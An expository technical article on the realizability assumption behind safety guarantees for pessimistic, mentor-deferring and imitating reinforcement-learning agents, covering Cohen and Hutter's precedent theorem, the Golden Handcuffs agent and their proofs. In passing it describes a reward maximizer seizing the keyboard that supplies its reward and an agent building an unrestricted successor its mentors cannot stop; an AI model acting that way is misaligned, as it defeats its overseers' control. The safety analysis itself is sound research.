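# The realizability assumption in guarantees for pessimistic and mentor-deferring agents

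## Model classes, mentors and the assumption that the truth is included

A mentor-deferring agent is a learning program that can choose its own action or let its mentor, a trusted person or policy, choose for it. A pessimistic agent guards against the bad outcomes that its plausible models of the world allow, for instance by picking the plan with the best worst case. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have proved safety guarantees for some agents of both kinds. Most of the proofs assume realizability, which means that the process generating the agent's experience is one of the hypotheses the agent started with. When this assumption is false, the problem is called misspecification.

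The realizability assumption is convenient in mathematics but doubtful almost everywhere else. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that such an agent is smaller than its environment and so cannot store an exact model of it.

### The agent and its mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a general setting. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy gives the probabilities of the next action after any history. A world-model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history and action. The environment never resets, and no situation has to occur twice.

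The agent starts with a model class $\mathcal{M}$, a countable set of world-models (one whose members can be listed, even if the list never ends). Each world-model $\nu$ has a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$, the probability the agent gives it before seeing any data, and the weights sum to 1. After each step, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened and then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The updated weights are the posterior. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two models of a lever, one in which a pull pays off with probability 0.9 and one in which it pays off with probability 0.5. A single payoff moves the weights to about 0.64 and 0.36, whereas a single failure would have moved them to about 0.17 and 0.83.

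Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and adds them in order to a "top set" until the set holds more than a fixed share of the posterior, say 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the models in that set. This makes the agent reluctant to try anything new, which is why it has a mentor. The agent also keeps a class $\mathcal{P}$ of mentor-models, with its own prior, and updates their weights only on the steps where the mentor chose the action. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world-model and one mentor-model from their posteriors and computes what that mentor would earn in that world. The mentor acts if this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

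### Log loss, divergence and supermartingales

The log loss of a forecast is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is one half, 2.3 when $p$ is one tenth, and infinite when $p$ is zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a true process $\mu$ to a model $\nu$ is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with $\nu$ instead of $\mu$ when $\mu$ generates the data. It is zero only if the two agree. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads probability 0.9, it is 0.51 per toss.

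A Bayesian agent forecasts with the mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu$, the average of its models weighted by its beliefs. If the true process $\mu$ is in the class, then one term of that sum is $w(\mu)\mu$ and the other terms are not negative, so for every sequence $x$

$$\xi(x) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x).$$

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total extra log loss, summed over all time, is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this inequality, dominance, the most important property of the mixture. With a weight of one in a thousand on the truth, the agent pays at most 6.9 in extra log loss, whether it runs for a hundred steps or a billion. An error of constant size that recurred forever would exceed that budget, so the errors have to fade. (For an acting agent this covers only the consequences of the actions it takes. It can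 stay wrong indefinitely about what it never tries.)

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has at most a one-in-$k$ chance of ever reaching $k$. The ratio of a rival model's likelihood to the truth's is a supermartingale. For example, if a coin is fair and a rival model gives heads probability 0.9, each toss multiplies the ratio by 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so the average factor is 1. The inverse of the truth's posterior weight is therefore a supermartingale too. If the truth starts with weight 0.1, the chance that its weight ever drops below 0.001 is at most 1%.

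This argument requires one of the two models being compared to be true. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the agent holds only the models 0.5 and 0.9. Each flip then multiplies the likelihood ratio of the second model to the first by $0.7 \times 1.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 1.32$ on average, so the ratio is no longer a supermartingale. The 1% guarantee doesn't apply because it covers the true model, which isn't in the agent's class.

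### What realizability requires

Realizability holds when the true environment $\mu$ is a member of $\mathcal{M}$ and $w(\mu) > 0$. Most of the bounds depend on $w(\mu)$, the weight of the truth. If every member of a countable class has positive weight, membership is enough, and Cohen and Hutter write the assumption as $\mu \in \mathcal{M}$. Realizability does not hold if $\mathcal{M}$ contains only a good approximation of $\mu$. Several other conditions have similar names but support different conclusions.

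One problem is that a class can contain the truth without giving it positive prior weight. Suppose an agent has a uniform prior over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, and the true bias is 0.7. The true bias is in the class, but a density gives any single point probability zero, and Bayes' rule never makes a zero probability positive. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this the zero prior problem. Prediction still works reasonably well. Hutter shows that for smooth families with $d$ parameters, the bound on extra log loss grows like $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$ with the number of observations $n$. For the coin, the bound is about 3.3 after a thousand tosses and 6.8 after a million. An agent that ranks individual hypotheses by posterior weight does worse, because every weight is zero.

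A grain of truth, in the sense of dominance, means that the mixture gives every event at least some fixed positive fraction of its true probability. Realizability implies this condition, with $w(\mu)$ as the fraction, but the condition can hold without realizability. Suppose one hidden toss of a fair coin decides whether world A or world B runs forever. This process is neither A nor B, yet an agent that assigns probability 1/2 to each has a mixture equal to the truth. The bounds on the mixture's predictions still hold, but proofs that follow the posterior weight of the true hypothesis would need restating, because the true process is not one of the agent's hypotheses.

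The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory, and papers use it for conditions of different strength. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that players in an endlessly repeated game learn to predict each other if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in play. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the phrase for positive prior probability on the other players' policies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) separates two versions. The basic version requires only absolute continuity, meaning that any event with probability zero under the mixture also has true probability zero. This is weaker than dominance. If a world announces a positive whole number $N$ with probability $2^{-N}$ and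 the mixture gives it probability $3 \cdot 4^{-N}$, the mixture gives every $N$ positive probability, but no fixed positive fraction of the true probability is a lower bound on the mixture's probability for every $N$. The strong version requires the mixture to include the true environment with positive weight $w$, which caps the ratio of true to mixture probability at $1/w$.

Both versions also require each player's best response to belong to the class of policies that the players consider, so adding policies to the class can violate the requirement. Leike and colleagues give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every policy in the class cooperates until some fixed time, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A Bayesian player's best response to any prior over this class is also in the class. This is no longer true if the class also includes tit-for-tat,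 the policy that copies the opponent's last move. In contrast, adding environments to a class that contains a fixed true environment never violates ordinary realizability, though it may reduce the weight on the true environment.

Approximate realizability means that some hypothesis in the class is close to the truth, so its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Cohen and Hutter measure the gap between two models as the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event over the next $k$ steps. Two coins with biases 0.70 and 0.71 differ by 0.01 over one toss, but the gap approaches 1 as $k$ grows, because the long-run frequency of heads distinguishes them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is about 0.00024 per toss, or about 2.4 over ten thousand tosses and 240 over a million. A model that is very accurate over a short horizon can therefore be useless as a substitute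 for the truth in a guarantee that covers an agent's whole lifetime.

Some papers do specify how far the truth may be from the model class. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025), on learning from an expert's recorded behavior, notes that a worst-case error of $\varepsilon$ in the value function would add only a term of the same order to its bounds. It calls a worst-case limit on the error too strong an assumption to be of much interest, and instead requires closeness only in the situations the expert visits.

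Reinforcement learning theory uses "realizability" for several assumptions, which differ in what the chosen class must contain. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* describes the premise that the class contains the true model or value function as a "universally adopted assumption" of methods that learn models or value functions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes classes that contain the true model, classes that contain the optimal value function (the best expected future reward from each state and action), and classes that contain an optimal policy.

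If a model class contains the true model, then the optimal value functions of its models include the true one. The converse fails because a model can be wrong about the color of a light that never affects the reward and still yield the right value function. This difference is serious for safety, since a disaster may not affect the reward either.

These conditions also behave differently as a class grows. Many value-based methods need Bellman completeness, a stronger condition that requires the class to be closed under the update that computes one value function from another. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a single function to the class can destroy completeness. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018) assumes a finite class that contains the true model, which is the condition closest to the Bayesian one. A uniform prior over such a class would give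 the true model a weight of one over the number of models.

### The environment and the mentor as separate assumptions

An agent with a mentor may need two realizability assumptions. For their performance results, Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is in $\mathcal{M}$ and that the mentor's true policy is in $\mathcal{P}$. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. For example, a warehouse robot might have an exact model of the shelves but no correct model of its supervisor, or the reverse.

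An agent that only imitates needs just the assumption about the mentor, who is usually called the demonstrator in imitation learning. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) assume nothing about the environment, because their imitator never has to predict it. They do assume that the demonstrator's policy is in a countable class with positive weight. They leave approximate realizability out of scope and concede that "in many contexts, the realizability assumption is infeasible." *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) argues that requiring a class to contain the expert's value function is often a substantially weaker assumption than requiring one to contain the expert's policy. For example, an expert who picks among several correct answers by habit may have a complicated policy but a simple value function.

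Realizability can hold even when the environment changes over time, because world-models take the whole history as input. For example, "heads with probability 0.5 for the first thousand tosses and 0.9 after that" is one fixed hypothesis. An agent whose class contains only coins of constant bias is misspecified here. Adding a hypothesis for a switch at each possible time $t$, with weight $1/(t(t+1))$, includes the truth with a weight of about one in a million, which limits the extra log loss to about 13.8. Realizability can also hold in principle when the causes of change are hidden. Averaging over them gives definite probabilities for the next observation given the history, and the class has to contain the resulting rule.

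The same reasoning covers, up to a point, a mentor who gets careless when tired. If the history records the time of day, a single policy can be careful in the morning and careless in the evening. If the cause is a bad night's sleep that the history doesn't record, the policy is an average over good and bad nights, and mistakes earlier in the day make later ones more likely. A class that contains only mentors of constant skill excludes both policies.

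A mentor who tires from the agent's queries is harder to include in the model class. In Cohen and Hutter's setting, the history lists actions, observations and rewards, but not who chose each action, so this mentor has no policy of the required form unless the observations reveal how often the agent has asked. Cohen and colleagues include the record of queries in the history, so their class can contain this mentor and realizability can hold. But the mentor violates a further condition they call fairness, which requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator respond to the query record. Their bound on the probability of bad events depends on fairness, though their results on how often the imitator asks and on its convergence to the demonstrator do not. The bound requires fairness because it compares the imitator's run with one in which the demonstrator acts the whole time, and a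 person who tires from being asked would be at their worst in that second run.

### Why the assumption bears on safety

Demski and Garrabrant note that even if the truth is not in the agent's model class, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis $\nu$ in the class by at most $\ln(1/w(\nu))$. But even the best hypothesis in the class may predict poorly. They also list problems other than poor prediction: the posterior can oscillate forever, stated probabilities can fail to match frequencies, and estimates of hidden variables can be bad.

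A deferring agent has a more specific problem, because it asks for help only when its own hypotheses leave it unsure. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues, for example, gives each action the lowest probability that any model in its top set assigns, and queries with the leftover probability. If one model assigns 0.6 to turning left and 0.4 to turning right, and another assigns 0.3 and 0.7, the minimums are 0.3 and 0.4, so the imitator asks 30% of the time. If both models assign 0.6 and 0.4, it never asks. This is right if one of them is the true demonstrator. But if the real demonstrator would stop the car, both models are wrong and the imitator still doesn't ask. Bayesian learners can become very sure of a wrong model.

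A designer also can't count on checking the assumption against data beforehand. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves that realizability is not verifiable in general, using a class whose only member is the constant forecast of one half. In one case, each label is a fair coin toss, so the forecast is the best possible and realizability holds. In the other, a rule drawn at random beforehand gives each input a fixed label of 0 or 1, so realizability fails and the forecast has a mean squared error of 1/4 against that rule. With enough possible inputs, a sample of any given size will rarely contain the same input twice, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart much better than by guessing.

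## How safety proofs for pessimistic agents use the true environment

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem limits the probability that the agent will be the first to cause a given event, including a danger that nobody has described to it. The theorem applies to any event that a program could recognize within set limits on time and memory. Its proof requires the true environment to be in the model class. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proved a similar guarantee for an agent named Golden Handcuffs, using an argument that doesn't refer to the true environment.

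### The precedent theorem

The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with distant rewards counting less. For a policy $\pi$ in a world-model $\nu$ after a history $h$,

$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\Big],$$

where $t$ is the current step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps values between 0 and 1.

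Let $\mathcal{T}_\beta(h)$ be the agent's top set when the share of the posterior it must exceed is $\beta$. When the agent acts for itself, it follows

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{T}_\beta(h)} V^\pi_\nu(h),$$

and it works out both the set and the policy afresh at every step. Of the agent's two reasons to defer, the safety proof uses only the zero condition, under which the mentor acts if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

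An event $E$ is a set of histories that each end in an action, and it happens when the agent's history joins that set. For example, $E$ might contain every history in which the controller of a chemical plant has just opened the drain valve on a hot tank. The theorem states that

$$P(\text{the agent is ever the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the weight of the truth and $c$ is a positive constant that depends on $E$. Except with this probability, if $E$ ever happens, it happens first through an action that the mentor chose.

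The event does not have to be visible when it happens. In a forum post on Cohen and Hutter's work, Cohen pointed out that "taking an action that will eventually cause a disaster with probability at least $p$" is also an event, although recognizing it may take far more computation than recognizing the disaster. $E$ could also be "taking an action that the mentor would never take". If a program can recognize such actions within the budget, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1.

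The agent can still behave differently from its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the environment gives a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. At every level of pessimism, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, so an observer could eventually distinguish it from the mentor.

### The proof

The proof starts with a modified copy of the true environment $\mu$, called $\mu_E$, which gives the same probabilities as $\mu$ until $E$ happens, and from then on every reward is zero. Suppose $\mu_E$ is in the model class. The constant $c$ is its prior weight divided by that of $\mu$.

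Until $E$ happens, both models assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio stays at $c$. A controller that has never opened the hot valve has no evidence against the hypothesis that opening it ends all reward.

Suppose the posterior weight of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$. The models outside the top set have a total weight below $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ must be in the top set. Any plan that begins by causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If no plan does, the zero condition applies and the mentor acts. The agent doesn't cause $E$ in either case.

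The agent can therefore fail only if the posterior weight of the true environment ever drops to $(1-\beta)/c$ or lower. The inverse of that weight is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at $1/w$ and would have to reach $c/(1-\beta)$, which is $cw/(1-\beta)$ times its starting value. Doob's inequality, which also gives the one-in-$k$ limit in the first section, bounds the probability that it ever reaches this value by $(1-\beta)/(cw)$.

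### Where the true probabilities cancel

The supermartingale step is where the proof needs realizability. Let $z$ be the inverse posterior weight of $\mu$ after some history and action, and let $x$ be the next observation and reward. By Bayes' rule, seeing $x$ changes $z$ to $z\,\xi(x)/\mu(x)$, where $\xi$ is the agent's mixture and both probabilities are conditional on the history and action. The world produces $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$, so the expected next value is

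$$\sum_x \mu(x) \cdot z\,\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)} = z \sum_x \xi(x) \le z.$$

The first $\mu(x)$ is the probability with which the world produces $x$, and the second is a forecast by one of the agent's hypotheses. They cancel because that hypothesis is the true one. The agent's policy doesn't appear in the calculation, so the result holds however the agent picks its actions. (Cohen and Hutter call $z$ a martingale, which would make the last step an equality. If the truth gives some outcomes probability zero, the sum leaves them out and can fall below 1. Doob's inequality holds in both cases.)

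If the true environment $\mu$ is not in the agent's model class, the proof has to use the inverse weight of some other model $\nu$, whose expected next value is $z \sum_x \mu(x)\,\xi(x)/\nu(x)$. Here $\mu(x)$ and $\nu(x)$ don't cancel, and the sum can exceed 1. For example, suppose the coin from the first section lands heads 70% of the time, and an agent gives equal weight to two models that put the probability of heads at 0.5 and 0.9. The mixture correctly forecasts 0.7 for the first toss, but the toss multiplies the inverse weight of the first model by 1.16 on average and that of the second by 1.44. Neither inverse weight is a supermartingale, so Doob's inequality doesn't limit how low either model's weight can go.

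The theorem would still hold under an assumption slightly weaker than full realizability. The product $cw$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$, and $\mu_E$ predicts as well as $\mu$ until $E$ happens, so the same cancellation works with $\mu_E$ in place of $\mu$. The class therefore needs a model that is exactly right until $E$ first happens, but no model in it has to be right about what happens afterward. This helps with catastrophes whose consequences nobody can model, but not with ordinary modeling errors, since the model must still be exact before $E$.

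### How much pessimism the bound requires

The bound requires $\beta$ to be very close to 1, even for generous priors. Suppose the truth has weight $w = 0.001$ and the switched copy has one hundredth of that, so $c = 0.01$ and $cw = 0.00001$. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, $1-\beta$ can be at most one in ten million. With $\beta = 0.95$, the formula gives an upper bound of 5,000, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

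Cohen and Hutter reply that the factor $w$ matters less than it seems, because the agent could first watch the mentor act for a long time and then use its posterior as the new prior. If this raised the weight of the true environment to 0.9, a $1-\beta$ of about one in eleven thousand would be enough. Watching doesn't improve $c$, however, because the true environment and its switched copy gain weight together as long as the mentor avoids $E$.

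The size of $c$ depends on how hard it is to specify $E$. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit of program, a switch that takes 20 bits to describe gives a $c$ of about one in a million. One setting of $\beta$ covers many events because the only random quantity in the proof is the weight of the true environment. If that weight always stays above $(1-\beta)/c$, the agent is not the first to cause any event whose constant is $c$ or larger. To choose $\beta$, the designers therefore only need a limit on how complicated the dangerous events are.

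In the post about his and Hutter's agent, Cohen conceded that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post that it wasn't clear any method of this kind could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

Cohen also expected much lower values of $\beta$ to be enough to avoid some important dangers. In Cohen and Hutter's example, an agent has two explanations for its rewards. Either they reflect how satisfied its operators are, or they are whatever someone types on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward maximizer has reason to try seizing the keyboard, if only to find out which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set assigns that plan a low worst-case value, because it expects seizing the keyboard to displease the operators.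 This requires the satisfaction model to hold a fair share of the posterior, and several percent would be enough for $\beta = 0.95$. The argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter say they have not settled the matter.

### The class must also contain the switch

Realizability alone isn't enough to prove the theorem. Suppose the plant's designers write a hundred models of how the tank responds to the valves, and one of them is exactly right. If none of the hundred includes a permanent loss of reward after the hot valve opens, then $\mu_E$ has weight zero and $c = 0$. If the true environment keeps giving reward after the accident, the agent can become certain of the true model and open the valve for the reward.

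The second assumption is therefore closure. For every model $\mu$ in the class and every event $E$ the designers care about, the class must also contain $\mu_E$, a version of $\mu$ that switches to zero reward when $E$ happens. Cohen and Hutter satisfy this assumption by taking all world-models that a program can simulate within given limits on time and memory. A program for $\mu_E$ runs the program for $\mu$ and checks at each step whether $E$ has happened. If the check at step $t$ takes at most $1/t$ of an allowed time limit, all the checks up to step $t$ fit within one such limit. The sum of two allowed limits is also allowed, so the combined program stays in the class.

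A universal model class covers every computable environment, so it includes these switches, but a bad prior over them can severely limit an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" for AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior. The dogmatic prior gives high weight to the hypothesis that any departure from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI may then always follow that policy and never discover that the hypothesis is false. A pessimistic agent has the same kind of belief by design and relies on its mentor to test that belief. If the mentor opens the hot valve and the rewards continue, the evidence rules out that switch.

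### The results on performance

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the value of their agent's own policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. These results need two assumptions that the safety theorem does not: that realizability holds for the mentor, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. The second assumption ensures that the zero condition eventually stops calling the mentor.

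This proof uses the true environment differently. The posterior weight of each model converges with probability 1 under the mixture, and therefore also under the truth, because the mixture dominates it. A lemma in Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) shows that each model either loses all its weight in the limit or merges with the truth, meaning that their predictions about the entire future converge. Cohen and Hutter show that the limits of the weights sum to 1, so after some time the top set contains only models that are merging with the truth. Its worst-case values for the policy the agent follows therefore become accurate. The lemma doesn't apply if the truth isn't in the model class.

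None of this gives a rate. The agent might need the mentor for a thousand steps or for a trillion.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

The guarantees for Ebtekar and Cohen's agent do include rates. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes models in which the reward can be $-L$, for some large $L$. The agent maximizes expected value under its whole mixture $\xi$ instead of taking the worst case over a top set of models. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and, under some of its models, a lot to lose.

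An override gives control to a mentor whenever the highest value the agent expects to achieve is $-1$ or lower. True values are never negative, so the override applies only when the mixture puts noticeable weight on the penalty. With $L = 1000$, a 0.2% chance of receiving $-1000$ forever is enough, because the expected value is then at most $0.998 - 2 = -1.002$.

To learn, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for short stretches. At step $t$, it starts a stretch with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the stretch lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the probability is 1% at the millionth step and a stretch lasts about 23 steps. The proof allows these stretches to take up about 35% of the first million steps, but only about 5% of the first billion.

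The performance guarantee bounds regret, defined here as how far the agent's value falls short of the best mentor's, with both measured from the history the agent has actually reached. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$, so the average shortfall goes to zero. Measuring from the present history avoids the known problem that no agent can have low regret in every environment if some mistakes are permanent. After such a mistake, a mentor taking over would do badly too, so the regret is small.

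The constants are so large that with $L = 1000$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $w = 0.001$ and a single mentor, the stated bound is worse than the trivial one (a squared shortfall of 1 at each step) until $T$ passes $10^{22}$.

One step in the published proof also appears to need repair. It sums, over all time steps, the squared distance between the forecasts of $\xi$ and $\mu$ for the whole future, and bounds the sum by $\ln(1/w)$. This bound holds for forecasts of the next step, but the sum for forecasts of the whole future can exceed it. Suppose the reward is always 1, and the agent gives equal weight to the truth and to a model in which the rewards stop after step 1,000. The distance is 1/2 at each of the first 1,000 steps, so the squares sum to 250, whereas $\ln 2$ is about 0.69. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* treats one-step, multi-step and infinite-horizon prediction as separate problems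 for this kind of reason. For forecasts over $n$ steps, a bound of about $n\ln(1/w)$ holds. The relevant forecast lengths grow only like $\ln T$, so the regret should still grow no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$, with a larger constant.

These finite bounds on total prediction error apply when the agent predicts with the whole mixture. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* compares mixtures with minimum description length, a method that predicts with a single well-chosen model. Both converge, but the single model converges exponentially more slowly.

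### Why the safety deferrals run out

The expected number of steps at which the override applies, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

With $L = 1000$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 0.001$, this comes to about 69,000 steps.

This is because false alarms make the mixture's predictions less accurate. Suppose the mixture gives probability $p$ to a negative reward at the next step, and the reward turns out not to be negative. A second forecaster that copied the mixture but ruled out negative rewards would have given the actual outcome a probability $1/(1-p)$ times as high on average, so its log loss would have been lower by at least $p$. No forecaster can have a lower expected log loss than the true environment, and by dominance the true environment's total log loss is at most $\ln(1/w)$ lower than the mixture's. The expected sum of the probabilities $p$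 is therefore also at most $\ln(1/w)$.

The factor $L$ arises because the override applies only when the mixture's discounted average chance of a negative reward is at least $1/L$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the agent also considers penalties further ahead, and a single false belief about a distant penalty can count against it at many steps.

The argument relies on the inequality $\xi \ge w\mu$ and on the true environment $\mu$ never giving a negative reward. If the mixture $\xi$ contains no grain of truth, the proof does not rule out the override applying forever. The regret bound depends on the same inequality.

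### A safety proof that holds for every history

The safety half of the Golden Handcuffs result uses stopping time complexity, a measure of how easy it is to single out the present moment. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) describes it as the information needed to specify when to stop while reading an infinite sequence, and credits the notion to Vovk and Pavlovic. The moment the hot valve first opens has low complexity because "stop when the hot valve first opens" is a short instruction, while an unremarkable moment in the middle of a long routine usually takes a longer one.

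The agent's prior comes from running a universal computer on random bits. The stopping probability $M(h)$ is the chance that a random program, reading the history as its input, halts after reading exactly $h$. Take any program that reproduces the agent's experience so far, and any program that halts after exactly $h$. A third program can run both of them, output what the first one predicts until the second one halts, and then output a reward of $-L$ forever. Combining the two costs a fixed number of bits, $b$. Of all the weight the mixture has on programs that fit the history, at least a share $2^{-b}M(h)$ therefore belongs to programs that predict the penalty from now on. The agent's value is then at most

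$$1 - (L+1)\,2^{-b}M(h),$$

and the override applies whenever $M(h)$ is at least $2^{b+1}/(L+1)$. The same calculation covers a history with a proposed action added at the end, so the agent never chooses an action that would lead to a moment this easy to single out.

It follows that if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, then the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has. Here $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether $E$ has just happened, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the universal computer. With a larger $L$, mentors would have to cause $E$ more times before the agent's own policy could, for example 36 times if $L$ is a thousand times the minimum.

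On a close reading, this argument doesn't use the true environment. The inequality holds for every finite history, including one produced by a process that no program in the mixture describes. The proof of the precedent theorem has to show that the weight of the true model rarely falls too far, whereas the Golden Handcuffs proof uses the mixture as a whole. Each program that fits the history has twins that fit it equally well and predict the penalty. Evidence against a program counts equally against its twins, so the twins' share of the total weight doesn't shrink. The twins of a wrong program therefore deter the agent from $E$ as effectively as the twins of the true one would.

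The same reasoning seems to extend to Cohen and Hutter's agent, under a stronger condition on the prior. Suppose every model without the switch has a switched twin of its own, whose prior weight is at least 1% of the model's. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the twins together hold at least $0.01/1.01$ of the posterior, or about 0.99%. If $\beta$ is at least 0.9901, the models outside the top set hold less than that, so the top set contains at least one twin. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, whatever the true environment is, provided some model gives the history a positive probability. The precedent theorem assumes less about the prior, since it only requires the true environment's twin to have positive weight, but in the earlier example it needed a $\beta$ of 0.9999999.

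This kind of safety has drawbacks. Each additional bit in the description of $E$ doubles the $L$ required, and so doubles the limit on the number of safety deferrals. The override doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also blocks beneficial results that no mentor has achieved. With a large enough $L$, it even applies at steps whose number is easy to describe, such as the millionth. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, and a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop it. Their universal prior is also uncomputable.

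Both safety results limit what the agent does on its own. To conclude that $E$ never happens, we must also assume that the mentors never cause it, even when they take over partway through something the agent has started. The table lists what each proof requires.

| Result | Truth in the model class? | Rich model class? | Mentor who avoids $E$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter: value at least matches the mentor's, and deferring fades | Yes, and the true mentor in the class of mentor-models | No | No |
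| Cohen and Hutter: agent is probably not the first to cause $E$ | Yes, at least up to the first $E$ | Yes, with a switched copy of the truth | Only to conclude that $E$ never happens |
| Golden Handcuffs: regret against the best mentor | Yes, or at least a grain of truth | No | No |
| Golden Handcuffs: limit on safety deferrals | Yes, or at least a grain of truth | No | No |
| Golden Handcuffs: agent's own policy is never the first to cause $E$ | No | Yes, a universal prior | Only to conclude that $E$ never happens |

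## Imitators, harm guardrails and advised learners that assume the truth is included

The guarantees for an imitator depend on a class of demonstrator-models rather than world-models. Harm guardrails need hypotheses about when harm occurs, and advised learners need joint hypotheses about the world and an adviser. Nearly all of these proofs require the true hypothesis to remain among those the system considers plausible.

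### The imitator's guarantees

Cohen and colleagues define the imitator's top set with a fraction $\alpha$. The imitator ranks its demonstrator-models by posterior weight, and a model enters the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Suppose four models have weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.1$, only the first two enter, because the third has about 8% of the combined weight of the first three. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the third enters as well. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious.

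Let $w$ be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, which is positive by the paper's realizability assumption (Assumption 1). By the same supermartingale argument used for Cohen and Hutter's agent, the probability that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most $\alpha/w$.

As long as the true policy is in the set, the imitator cannot be much more likely than the demonstrator to take any action. Suppose the demonstrator would take an action with probability $q$, and the imitator defers with probability $\theta$. The probability that the imitator picks the action without deferring is the lowest that any top model assigns to it, which is at most $q$. Deferring adds $\theta q$, so the total is at most $(1+\theta)q$. If the demonstrator would never run a red light, the imitator never does either. If the true policy is not in the set, every top model might give a dangerous action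 more probability than the demonstrator does, in which case the bound fails.

The factors $1+\theta$ multiply over time, so the imitator also has to defer less and less. The bound on deferring is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, $\theta$ cannot keep returning to 10%, or to any other fixed level, forever. The cube comes from two sources. The top models' squared disagreements have a finite sum on the data the imitator sees, and it sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability $\theta$, which adds a third factor. This bound needs realizability too, since the proof shows that the top models come to agree by showing that each of them approaches the truth.

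Cohen and colleagues use these results to bound the probability that the imitator causes any event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted the whole time. The bound shrinks very slowly as the event gets rarer under the demonstrator, roughly as the inverse cube of the logarithm of its probability.

### Half a million demonstrator-models

In the paper's toy experiment, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Each model specifies all twelve probabilities, so the class has $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ models, including the true one. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

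With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. A client wanted a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help at about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

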